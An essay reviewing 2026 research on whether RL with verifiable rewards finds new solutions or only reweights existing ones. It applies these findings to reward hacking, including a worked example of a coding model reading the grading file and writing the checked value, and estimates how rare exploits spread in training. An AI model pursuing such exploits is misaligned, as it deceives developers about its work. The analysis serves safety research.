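*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that pass@256 can fall during training even while the model learns to solve new problems. If a problem yields one success in 8 rollouts, the simplest estimate of its success rate is 1/8. At that rate, pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, or about 10^−15 below 1. More training on the problem can make the right answer more reliable, but the model can already solve it in 256 attempts. The update still concentrates probability on the solutions the model happens to sample, which can reduce the variety needed to solve other problems.

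The estimate of 1/8 is crude, since a problem with a much lower success rate may succeed once in 8 rollouts by luck. Chen, Zheng and colleagues therefore also average over all the success rates that could have produced each count of successes. A problem with no success in 8 rollouts could then contribute about 32 times as much to pass@256 as a problem with one success. But most updates go to problems with at least one success, even in the first pass through the data.

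One experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems. The share of training problems that the model solved in at least 7 of 8 rollouts grew from 16% to 64%. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, its average single-attempt success rate (pass@1) on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

To check whether the model had learned to solve any new problems even as the total fell, the researchers tracked 265 held-out problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. They gave the model another 256 attempts at each problem at six points during training.

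| Successes in 256 attempts | After pass 2 | After pass 20 | At any of six checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 70 | 38 | 134 |
| At least 2 | 27 | 17 | 64 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 3 | 11 |

By the end of training, the model solved 38 problems that the base model had not, but failed 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved. Many gains came early and later disappeared, so comparing only the base and final models would miss them.

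As with the OLMo-2-1B counts, chance could explain many of these gains. If a problem's success rate hasn't changed and its two batches of 256 attempts contain one success between them, that success falls in the later batch half the time. With five successes, all five fall in the later batch only 3% of the time. Most of the gains after pass 2 were single successes, and testing six checkpoints created six opportunities for a lucky one. At least 61 problems had exactly one success in the base model's 256 attempts, so a second batch from the same model would probably have solved many problems that the first missed. Running that second batch would be the most direct check. The 11 problems with at least five successes are better evidence of learning, but they make up only 4% of the 265.

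### How failures alone can teach

One experiment updated the model only on problems where all 8 current rollouts failed. Even without positively rewarded rollouts to learn from, the model's pass@256 rose above the base model's on both difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes produced progressively larger declines.

Under GRPO, the model would have learned nothing from these groups, even with a reward of −1 for each wrong answer, because subtracting the group's average reward leaves every advantage at zero. Chen, Zheng and colleagues instead keep the −1 as a penalty when all eight answers are wrong. The update makes those answers less likely and, since the probabilities must sum to one, makes other answers more likely.

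When an update penalises a wrong method, most of the freed probability goes to other wrong methods. Suppose the model begins with one wrong method 90% of the time, another wrong method 9.9% of the time, and the right method 0.1% of the time. If the model samples the first method and is penalised, more than 99% of the freed probability goes to the second. When it samples the second, most of the probability goes back to the first.

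Averaged over all possible samples, these exchanges between failures cancel out and leave a small push towards success. If p is the success rate, a failed rollout pushes the model towards success p/(1 − p) times as strongly, on average, as a successful rollout with a reward of +1 would. At a success rate of 1%, a failure's push is about a hundredth as strong as a success's. At one in 100,000, it is about a hundred-thousandth as strong, and the random exchanges between failures overwhelm it.

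The experiment probably worked mainly on problems that the model could already solve occasionally. If the model has a 99% chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts, it still has an 87% chance of failing all 8 rollouts. It can learn much more from failures on such problems than from failures on problems with a success rate of one in 100,000. The result shows that training can raise pass@256 without reinforcing any success on the training problems, but it doesn't show that training with penalties alone can find very rare solutions.

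The researchers then built a practical method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, which gives most weight to problems with few or no observed successes and ignores those with four or more. Pass@256 on AIME 2025 rose from 53.3% for the base model to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On the three larger benchmarks, the method stayed within half a point of the base model, whereas an ordinary policy-gradient method lost between 4 and 10 points. Each figure comes from a single training run. The results are stronger evidence that the narrowing can be avoided than that training reaches new solutions.

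### Reinforcement learning before fine-tuning

The usual order of training may also contribute to the narrowing. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. They trained each checkpoint in three separate ways: GRPO alone, supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, and fine-tuning followed by GRPO. On GSM8K, GRPO alone raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18% for a checkpoint that had seen only 4 billion tokens, and pass@8 and pass@32 also rose significantly.

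Reinforcement learning had a different effect after fine-tuning, which had already raised pass@32 considerably. GRPO raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that GRPO was refining solutions the model had already seen for the same questions during fine-tuning. Without those solutions, they argue, the model had to discover its own.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues applied RLVR directly to Qwen base models and still saw pass@k fall at large k. Qwen's unpublished pretraining data may contain many worked solutions, which could have a similar effect to fine-tuning. The difference in k also matters, because Yue and colleagues' curves often crossed only after tens or hundreds of attempts, while Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32. A weak early checkpoint has so much room to improve that almost any useful training could raise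 its pass@32.

Direct training also had uneven success. For some copies between 4 and 10 billion tokens, runs with certain random seeds failed to improve, and the reported results exclude them. On the harder MATH benchmark, direct training compared less favorably with fine-tuning. A model with 4 billion parameters started with higher scores but gained no more from reinforcement learning, whereas an extra 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical pretraining data increased the gains substantially. Unlike in BroRL, more rollouts per prompt did not change the final result. Copies with higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had higher pass@k afterwards, so even the training that expanded the model's range depended on what the model could already do.

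### Two ways to steer the search

In ordinary sampling, how often an approach is explored depends on how likely the model already is to produce it. An approach with probability p takes 1/p rollouts on average to appear once. Two methods from the Korean university KAIST and the company DeepAuto.ai are designed to reduce that number.

Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, change the target of the KL penalty by multiplying the reference model's probability for each answer by a guide function, q, which is larger for answers they want the model to explore. If q is 10 for some unusual approach and 1 for everything else, training treats that approach as though the reference model had made it ten times as likely. This is equivalent to keeping the ordinary penalty and adding a bonus for certain tokens. Since nobody knows in advance which rare answers are right, *SAGE* derives q from the model's own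 predictions. One version favours tokens to which the model gives low probability. Another favours points where the model spreads its probability over several continuations, which are more likely to mark a real choice of method.

*SAGE* leaves the strict support unchanged but can bring rare answers into the effective support. The proof shows only that a suitable q exists, so the evidence for the method is experimental. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding the guide to three algorithms improved both pass@1 and pass@256 over the unmodified versions. Lee, Kang and Hwang keep the penalty because, they argue, training without it can lead to reward hacking.

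*Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) changes the prompt instead. For each problem, GPT-4o mini suggests two strategies, such as "Pythagorean theorem", without solving the problem or checking that they help. Each rollout gets one of these hints or none. If a hint raises the chance that a rollout uses an approach from one in 10,000 to one in 20, the expected number of rollouts needed to find that approach falls from 10,000 to 20. An extra term in the objective then trains the model to produce the successful answers without the hint.

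Starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the method reached an average single-attempt score of 48.9% on five mathematics benchmarks with 8 rollouts per prompt. GRPO scored 45.4% with 8 rollouts, 48.7% with 32 and 45.1% with 64, so adding rollouts eventually lowered its score. With hints, 8 rollouts did as well as 32 without them and used about a third of the compute. On one AIME problem, the method amplified a decisive use of the shoelace formula (which gives a polygon's area from its corners) that GRPO sampled only once. But the hints come from another model, so this result shows what training can reach with outside help. Random hints worked better than those ranked as most helpful, which indicates that variety mattered more than the quality of any one hint.

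### Unmeasured rare successes, and the prediction for exploits

One objection to all of this evidence is that the "new" solutions were already in the base model at rates too low to measure. If a model fails 256 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even 8,192 failures in a row rule out only rates above about one in 2,700. In almost any of these experiments, training that raises a success rate from one in 10,000 to one in ten would look like discovering a new solution, although reweighting solutions the base model already had could produce the same result.

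The objection always holds for strict support, but it doesn't affect the practical claim that a solution nobody could find in the base model's samples later became common. It also doesn't imply that the model had to find the solution in one step. Earlier training may teach the model skills that it can combine, so a solution can become likely enough to sample long after training began. The studies don't measure how far a solution's probability had to rise. Most of the clear gains involve problems that the base model might have solved with slightly more samples, and no experiment shows a success rate rising from a known one in a million.

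If this position holds for exploits, a clean sample from the base model is only weak evidence that a long run will stay clean. Suppose one rollout in a million contains an exploit. A developer who draws 10,000 samples before training has a 99% chance of seeing none, but a run as long as ProRL v2 would sample it about 25 times even if its rate stayed at the starting level. The rate may also rise before the exploit earns any reward, as training changes the model's behaviour or penalises honest attempts that keep failing. If the reference model is reset after the exploit has spread, the KL penalty will then pull the model towards a reference that already uses the exploit. The position therefore predicts that longer and broader runs will turn up exploits that shorter ones miss, and that samples from later checkpoints will contain some exploits that are absent from an equally large sample from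 the base model.

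## The case that it depends on which component skills the base model has

A model can fail a problem a thousand times because it can't do one of the steps, or because it can do every step but almost never gets them all right in one attempt. Pass@k is zero in both cases. Several recent studies argue that reinforcement learning can often assemble a solution from steps the model already has, but stalls when a step is missing. On this view, whether training reaches new solutions depends on what the model could already do.

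### How a solution can be much rarer than its steps

If the steps of a solution succeed independently, the chance of completing it is the product of the chances of completing each step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) build their argument on this fact in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time completes all five 0.3^5, or 0.24%, of the time. If training raises each step to 70%, the model completes all five 0.7^5, or 17%, of the time. Slightly more than doubling the success rate of each step therefore makes the complete solution about 70 times as likely. The effect grows with the number of steps. For a ten-step solution, going from 30% to 90% per step raises the success rate from one in 170,000 to 35%.

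Reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it almost never solved before, without ever rewarding a complete solution to one, if it rewards the individual steps. Wang and colleagues tested this idea on four invented algebra systems. In one of them, each element is a set of three letters, and combining two elements adds them letter by letter, so A,C,Z combined with B,B,C gives B,D,B. They used GRPO to train Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 12,800 problems with a single operation, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations. Of the test problems that a starting model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least one in eight after training, and the average success rate on that 22.6% was 60%.

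However, a problem could count as "unsolvable" even if the starting model could occasionally solve it. A problem with a 0.24% success rate has a 73% chance of producing 128 straight failures, but a 92% chance of producing at least one success in 1,024 attempts. Some of these problems were therefore probably within the starting models' effective support at the budgets Yue and colleagues used. The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations that they had previously mastered.

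### Learning f(g(x)) from f and g

Being good at the steps isn't always enough, because the model also has to chain them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the two abilities in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings, for example by removing adjacent duplicate letters, and gave them uninformative names such as func_16.

The researchers first taught the functions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by rejection fine-tuning, which samples answers from the model, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. The prompts that produced these answers included each function's code, but the researchers removed it before training, so the model had to remember what each function did. In the second stage, they trained the model on problems such as func_2(func_16(x)), rewarding only the right final string. They then tested it on functions they had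 kept out of the second stage.

| Second stage of training | One function | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | about 90% | below 25% | near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | – | 64% | 27% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | – | 15% | at most 2.6% |

At 90% accuracy per function, a model whose errors were independent would solve 81% of two-function problems and 73% of three-function problems. The model in the top row scored far below that, so errors on individual functions can't account for its low scores. Yuan and colleagues had another language model classify the errors on three-function problems. Before training on pairs, more than half of the answers ignored the composition, for instance by computing only one function, and more than 35% misread how the functions were nested. After reinforcement learning on pairs, no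 answers ignored the composition, and most of the remaining errors were mistakes within a single function. Wang and colleagues' models may have avoided trouble with composition because repeating one operation along a chain resembles ordinary arithmetic.

After training on a mixture of single functions and pairs, the model's lead over its starting model also grew with more attempts on hard problems, the opposite of Yue and colleagues' crossing curves. On problems with five nested functions, the lead was 4 percentage points with one attempt and about 25 points with 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank as attempts increased. Yuan and colleagues conclude that earlier studies found only reweighting partly because they trained and tested on problems that the base model could already solve, so training put little pressure on it to learn anything else.

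But the starting model could already solve many two-function problems given enough attempts. The training also discarded every prompt on which all 16 rollouts failed, so the model could learn only from pairs it had solved itself. It learned to solve deeper problems through generalisation. The experiment doesn't show reinforcement learning finding a kind of solution that the model never sampled during training.

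Learning to chain skills also helped with Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned Countdown's basic skills solved 17% of the three-number puzzles without reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to 20%, and training that included pairs of functions raised it to 35%, although neither run contained Countdown problems. A model that had the same training on pairs but lacked Countdown's basic skills failed completely.

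Other work also indicates that the training problems need to require composition. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach models pairs of mathematical skills, one skill at a time. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but mostly failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on composed tasks also improves the individual skills, whereas training on individual skills may not be enough for composed tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary mathematics problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the original problems scored 40% on chains of three, compared with 69% when trained on chains of two. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 58% and 78%. These gains extend the finding to larger models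 and more natural problems, but the models could already solve many of the longer chains.

The shape of a composition matters as well as its length. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tracked the structure of Countdown solutions during training. Models learned solutions that split the work evenly between two sub-problems before they learned long, lopsided ones with the same number of parts.

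### Compressed steps in a fully auditable task

Llama's pretraining data is full of nested function calls, so Yuan and colleagues' training may have amplified a pattern the model already had. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, raise this objection and avoid it by pretraining a small model from scratch. They generated all its pretraining text from a grammar of 20 symbols, in which each symbol can expand into certain short strings and each of those strings can contract back into its symbol. The text consisted of random chains of these expansions and contractions, applied one at a time.

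For reinforcement learning, the researchers expanded a single symbol into a long string and rewarded the model for contracting it back to that symbol. The model could use at most 256 tokens per answer. A Level 1 problem can be solved one step at a time within that limit. Solving a Level 2 problem this way takes one step more than fits, Level 3 takes two more, and so on up to Level 5, so the model has to do several steps at once on every level above the first. Training covered Levels 1 to 3.

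With 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems per level, the base model solved 62.5% of the problems on Level 1, 18.75% on Level 2, one problem on Level 3, and none on Levels 4 and 5. After GRPO, the model could solve problems on the two hardest levels within 16 attempts. The base model had failed all 16,384 attempts on each of those levels, so its average success rate there was below about one in 5,500, at 95% confidence. This is stronger evidence of expansion than most of the mathematics results provide, because those often use 256 attempts per problem.

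Since the grammar is known, the researchers could classify every step the model wrote. A "macro" contraction compresses consecutive steps. For example, if ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, the model can turn bae directly into a. A "parallel" contraction performs two unrelated steps at once. Early in training, successful answers consisted mostly of single steps, which the model was learning to perform more reliably, so a comparison made at iteration 5,000 would have shown little besides reweighting. Macro contractions started to become more common around that iteration and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500, while parallel ones spread later. The model found new macros fastest around iteration 10,000, and by the end it was mostly reusing macros that had appeared at earlier checkpoints.

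Rejection fine-tuning on the same prompts improved faster at first but then levelled off. It also produced many shortcuts, but a large share of them broke the rules of the grammar. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by looking at how each method treats a feature of a rollout, such as an illegal step. Suppose n of the G rollouts for a prompt succeed, and the feature appears in k₊ of the successes and k₋ of the failures. GRPO then changes the feature's frequency in proportion to

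k₊/n − k₋/(G − n).

If two of four rollouts succeed, an illegal step might appear in one success and both failures. The fraction of successes with the step minus the fraction of failures with it is then 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so GRPO makes the step rarer. Rejection fine-tuning instead discards the failures and trains the model to copy both successes, including the one with the illegal step.

The formula gives no protection against an illegal step that works. The reward depended only on the answer's format and its final symbol, so a model could have replaced the whole string with one symbol in a single illegal step, and even a random guess would have been right one time in 20. Illegal steps nevertheless stayed rare under GRPO, apparently because the base model seldom tried such jumps. If it had tried them often, some of its 32,768 attempts on Levels 4 and 5 would have succeeded by luck, but none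 did.

The researchers also varied the pretraining text. When contractions seldom followed one another, the model never reliably developed compressed steps later. Raising the overall share of contractions without making them follow one another as often didn't fix this. The model needed practice performing the steps in sequence as well as knowledge of each step.

A further experiment applied the same idea to Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logical circuits. The researchers replaced the names of the logic gates with meaningless tokens and fine-tuned the model to eliminate one gate at a time. They then ran GRPO with a limit of 128 tokens. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits that needed one, two, three and four compressions to fit, respectively, within 16 attempts. Before GRPO, it rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. All the solutions found after GRPO passed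 a step-by-step check, so none depended on an illegal shortcut.

| Simplification | Needed during reinforcement learning? | Correct uses on test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

Fine-tuning had not shown the model any of these simplifications. The trained model applied the first two to new variables, so it hadn't just memorised strings. It also generalised to the third, where, as in the first two, part of the expression always equals a constant and drops out. It never used the fourth, which works differently, even though that is a standard law of logic that Qwen's pretraining data very probably contained. Composition therefore generalised somewhat beyond the training problems, but only to a closely related simplification.

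### When no complete solution appears

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) turns the conditional position into two measurements that a developer could make before training. "Full-solution support" is the chance that the model produces at least one complete solution within the largest feasible number of samples. "Atomic primitive coverage" is the model's success rate on the required step it does worst, when the prompt supplies the right input and names the operation.

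Qu classifies a task as amplification when coverage and support are both high, because training only needs to make existing solutions more frequent. When coverage is high but support is low, the task is composition-limited: the model has the component skills but rarely combines them. When both are low, the task is acquisition-limited, and the model probably needs to learn a missing step by other means. High support with low coverage suggests a measurement error or a shortcut that the researcher hadn't thought of. Qu proposes locating a composition problem by giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it can finish.

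The test used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applied to 48213, F gives 82134, and G then gives 12134. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both, and an answer was rewarded only if every intermediate string was right. Qu prepared versions of three small models that differed in their supervised training, then gave each version the same 150 GRPO updates. The table shows single-attempt success on 150 held-out problems before and after GRPO, averaged over three GRPO runs.

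| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 worked compositions | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 worked compositions | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6% | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 worked compositions | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 worked compositions | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

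After learning both F and G, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved a held-out composition in 64 attempts per problem. The two Qwen models never improved, which Qu attributes to their having no complete solution to reward. Gemma did improve, and Qu found the reason in its training logs. Before GRPO, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 samples each. If the held-out problems were equally hard, a set of 150 would have contained no solvable problem about 64% of the time, so Gemma's zero on that test was unsurprising. Qu checked the logs only after seeing the result, but the episode shows that a small test can easily miss successes that training will find.

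The two Qwen models knew G, so 100 worked compositions were enough for them to produce complete solutions, which GRPO could then reinforce. The same 100 examples did not help models that had learned only F. This difference is the clearest evidence in the experiment that component skills matter.

Qu's measure of those skills did less well. After 300 worked compositions, the models that had never practised G alone still failed almost every isolated test of it, yet they used G correctly inside some complete solutions and improved under GRPO. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that coverage predicts anything beyond what full-solution support already predicts. Nearly all the outcomes in the table follow from whether the model could produce at least an occasional complete solution, as one would expect if the reweighting position is right.

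Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found a similar failure. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic in a small number system with relabelled digits. Some versions also saw examples that chained two problems together. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems greatly improved these versions, but a version that had learned only the individual problems didn't improve at all. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The results probably differ because Yuan and colleagues started training with pairs, which their model could sometimes solve, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of at least three.

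### Whether a composition is new

Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a strategy that solves previously unsolvable problems by combining existing abilities. A critic can reply that only the order of those abilities is new. Whether learning such a strategy counts as reweighting depends on which behaviour one measures. Suppose a model computes each function correctly 90% of the time and handles each level of nesting correctly 20% of the time. It solves a five-function problem about once in 1,000 attempts (0.9^5 × 0.2^4). If training raises only the nesting rate, from 20% to 90%, the model solves the same problem 39% of the time. Correct nesting was already common and became 4.5 times as frequent, which is plainly reweighting, but complete solutions became about 410 times as frequent. With more functions, complete solutions would have been too rare before training to find with any practical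 sampling budget.

For exploits, only the complete behaviour should count, because a half-finished exploit doesn't defeat a check. By that standard, Abdulsalam and colleagues have shown expansion in a small model, and their Qwen3-4B results suggest the same. However, the models in these experiments first earned rewards on easier problems. Wang and colleagues' models started with single operations, Yuan and colleagues' model with pairs, and Abdulsalam and colleagues' small model with Level 1 problems. Each then reached harder solutions through the abilities that training had already rewarded. The same algorithm achieved nothing with Qu's two Qwen models, where there was nothing easier to reward.

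The prediction about missing steps has held up so far. The model without Countdown's basic skills failed, and so did every model that knew only F. In another of Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiments, a model that had learned only to work backwards from an answer improved from 39% to 96% on problems that suit that method. On problems that suit working forwards, it stayed at 12%, close to the 9% that guessing among 11 possible answers would give. It didn't learn to work forwards during reinforcement learning, even though lucky guesses must have earned some rewards. All of these experiments used small models, artificial tasks and short training runs, and Yuan and colleagues don't claim that a model must have every step beforehand. A model might still learn a missing step that it can find by trial and error. The "steps" are also harder to identify in real programming work than in a task designed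 around two operations.

If this position holds for exploits, the ones to worry about are those made of ordinary steps. Suppose an exploit requires a coding model to find the grading file, read it, work out which value it checks, and write that value directly instead of solving the task. If the model takes each step 5% of the time, independently of the others, the whole exploit appears once in 160,000 rollouts. The first three steps are also useful for honest debugging, so training might raise each of them to 50% without ever rewarding the exploit. The exploit would then appear once in 160 rollouts. A reward for partial success, or an easier task on which a shorter version of the trick works, would have a similar effect. Training should still fail to find an exploit that depends on a fact the model doesn't know. A random eight-letter password, for example, has about 200 billion possibilities,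 and failed guesses reveal almost nothing about it. But if the password is in a file that the model can open, reading the file is another ordinary step. The position therefore predicts that a developer who samples only for complete exploits will miss some that training can produce, and that hiding a necessary fact will protect a grader only if the model can't look it up during a rollout.

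## How rare is too rare for training to find

The three positions first differ on whether an exploit's rate can rise before the exploit is first rewarded. On the reweighting view, the base model's rate is a reasonable estimate of the exploit's rate until that first reward. On the other two views, the rate can rise before then.

### The chance of a first hit

If an exploit appears in a share p of rollouts, its chance of turning up at least once in a run of N rollouts is pass@k with the whole run as the number of attempts:

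1 − (1 − p)^N.

For small p, this depends almost entirely on pN, the expected number of hits.

A fairly small run of 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt, draws 76,800 rollouts. An exploit that occurs in one in a million rollouts has about a 7% chance of appearing at least once. At one in 100,000 the chance is 54%, and at one in 10,000 it is 99.95%. A run ten times as long has about the same chance of sampling an exploit ten times as rare, so no single rate is too rare for every run.

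Pass@k is a coarse measure at this scale. If a model never produces an exploit in 1,024 samples, the largest budget that Yue and colleagues used, we can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%. A rate just under that limit would produce about 225 exploits in the training run. An exploit can also fall below Wu and colleagues' cutoff for effective support and still earn reward several times. To lower the limit to one expected exploit per run, a developer would need about 230,000 samples without the exploit, three times as many as the run draws.

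### One flaw, every prompt

A flaw in a shared grader can work on every prompt, so the model has far more chances to find it than to find a correct solution to one problem. If the run above uses 9,600 different prompts once each, the model makes 8 attempts at each problem. A solution with a rate of one in 10,000 attempts then has a 0.08% chance of appearing. An exploit with that same rate on every prompt could appear in any of the 76,800 attempts, and almost certainly would. It would be as hard to find as the solution only if its rate were about one in 96 million. Studies that count solved problems one at a time can therefore greatly understate training's ability to find a rare shared exploit.

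Expected hits add up across prompts, so the exploit's rate can vary from one prompt to another. If the rate is one in 1,000 on 1% of the prompts and zero on the rest, the chance of a hit is again 54%. Those prompts might be the ones that happen to mention the grader, and a test sample without them would give an estimated rate of zero. Expected hits also add up across exploits. With a hundred separate flaws, each exploited once in a million rollouts, the run is almost certain to hit at least one.

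This advantage exists only if the flaw is shared across problems, since training gets no more chances to find an exploit that works on a single problem than to find that problem's correct solution. Rewarding the exploit on one prompt must also make it more likely on others, and the size of that effect depends on how similar the prompts are.

### From one hit to a habit

A first hit only starts the process. Suppose each hit multiplies the exploit's rate by m. The first takes 1/p rollouts on average, the second 1/(mp), the third 1/(m²p), and so on. The waits add up to

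(1/p) × m/(m − 1).

If each hit raises the exploit's rate tenfold, the exploit takes only 11% longer to become common than it takes to get the first hit. If each hit doubles the rate, it takes twice as long as the first hit, and if each raises the rate by 20%, six times as long. The last two columns below give the chance that the exploit becomes common within 76,800 rollouts.

| Starting rate | Expected hits at that rate | At least one hit | Becomes common, if each hit doubles the rate | Becomes common, if each hit raises it tenfold |
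|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.7 | 99.95% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.77 | 54% | 9% | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.077 | 7% | under 0.01% | 2% |

If the base model samples an exploit once in 100,000 attempts, the run has a better than even chance of finding it. Whether the run learns the exploit depends mostly on the strength of each update, which varies with the learning rate, the clipping rule and the number of unlikely tokens involved. For example, if an update raises the probability of each of four necessary tokens by 20%, the exploit becomes about twice as likely. Only experiments with known loopholes can show how large the increase is in practice.

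The table also assumes that nothing lowers the rate between hits. *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, an anonymous submission to the ICLR 2026 conference, shows that rare successes can disappear even after they are rewarded. In a typical run, the share of problems that the model failed in all 16 rollouts first fell and then rose. After step 150, the model could no longer solve some problems that it had solved before training. The paper infers from this pattern that the cause is "ray interference", in which updates from frequently solved prompts dominate and reduce useful exploration on the others.

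### Competition with honest work

On prompts where honest work also earns full reward, the exploit has to compete with it. Geodesic, a group studying how a model's properties before reinforcement learning shape what it learns, analysed this competition in a toy model with three behaviours. Each behaviour i has a score, which the softmax function turns into a probability pᵢ. If rᵢ is the behaviour's reward and r̄ is the average reward, training changes the score in proportion to

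pᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄).

Two behaviours with the same reward have the same value in the brackets, so the more common one gets the larger push. If honest solutions start at 10% and the exploit at one in 100,000, the push towards honest solutions is 10,000 times as large. Geodesic proves that the ratio between two equally rewarded behaviours keeps growing in favour of whichever was more common at the start, provided that some other behaviour has a lower reward. The proof uses exact average updates. When updates are based on samples, chance also affects the outcome, and runs that started with the two behaviours equally likely ended up favouring different ones. Outcomes varied more with smaller batches and higher learning rates.

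Equal rewards are the best case for honest work. In another version of the toy model, honest attempts earn 0.8 on average because the model can't do every task, while the exploit always earns 1. If the exploit starts out rare, the model learns the honest behaviour first. But as the average reward approaches 0.8, honest work stops gaining probability, while the exploit still has an advantage of 0.2. With enough further training, the exploit becomes the dominant behaviour. During this phase, its rate grows at a speed roughly proportional to the square of that rate, so an exploit that is a thousand times rarer takes about a thousand times as long to spread. A low starting rate therefore delays the exploit, but how much that helps depends on the length of the run. Geodesic warns that the toy model doesn't prove that language models behave this way. It has a single task, and its results may depend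 on the softmax form.

GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others in its group. In a group of 8, the average advantage of a lone exploit is +2.65 if honest attempts never succeed, +0.93 if they succeed half the time, +0.23 if they succeed 90% of the time and +0.03 at 99%. The model therefore learns exploits mainly on tasks it can't do. Such tasks can make up much of a training set. *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration* reports that Qwen3-4B, given 32 attempts per prompt, found a correct answer on fewer than half of the prompts in DAPO-MATH-17K. Discarding groups with no success doesn't remove the danger, because a group in which one rollout succeeded by cheating is still kept.

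Some methods for preserving variety would remove the disadvantage an exploit has from being rare. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself makes training settle on a few of many equally good outcomes. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which makes the final frequencies proportional to the rewards. If honest work and an exploit both earn a reward of 1, each would end up as about half of the samples, however rare the exploit was when training first sampled it.

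### What a KL penalty can prevent

A KL penalty might seem to rule out an exploit that the reference model almost never produces. But at the optimum described by Wu and colleagues, a reward of 1 multiplies an output's weight by e^(1/λ), where λ is the penalty's weight. If the exploit is the only way to earn reward on a prompt and has probability q under the reference model, its final probability is

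q·e^(1/λ) / (q·e^(1/λ) + 1 − q).

For an exploit with a q of one in a trillion, this comes to about 2 in 100 million at λ = 0.1, 7% at λ = 0.04 and 99.7% at λ = 0.03. A strong penalty can suppress the exploit, but a modest reduction in λ removes that protection. GRPO weakens the penalty's effect because it divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 for right-or-wrong rewards. The gap between a success and a failure is then at least 2 instead of 1, so a λ of 0.08 under GRPO restrains the exploit no more than 0.04 does in the formula.

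These figures are for the usual "reverse" KL penalty, which averages over the trained model's own outputs. A "forward" penalty averages over the reference model's outputs and mainly penalizes the trained model for rarely producing what the reference often produces. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum under the forward penalty and shows that the strategy with the highest reward can still take nearly all the probability. If the exploit earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the exploit's probability is at least 1 − λ, or 96% at λ = 0.04, for any q above zero. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that both kinds of penalty tend to produce concentrated target distributions when the weight is low and the rewards are equal.

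Two other analyses also find that a penalty limits how far training goes but doesn't reliably stop it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves, under mild assumptions, that repeated GRPO updates converge to a success rate above the reference model's, where successful exploits count as successes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with an unreliable checker and finds that any penalty keeps bad behaviour from taking over completely. But as the penalty's weight approaches zero, training can settle arbitrarily close to a complete takeover.

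These results all describe where training settles if it finds the exploit. The run of 76,800 rollouts would have only a one in 13 million chance of sampling an exploit that appears once in a trillion rollouts. At low penalty weights, the grader is protected mainly because training samples too few rollouts to find the exploit, and the penalty adds very little protection.

### When the rate changes during training

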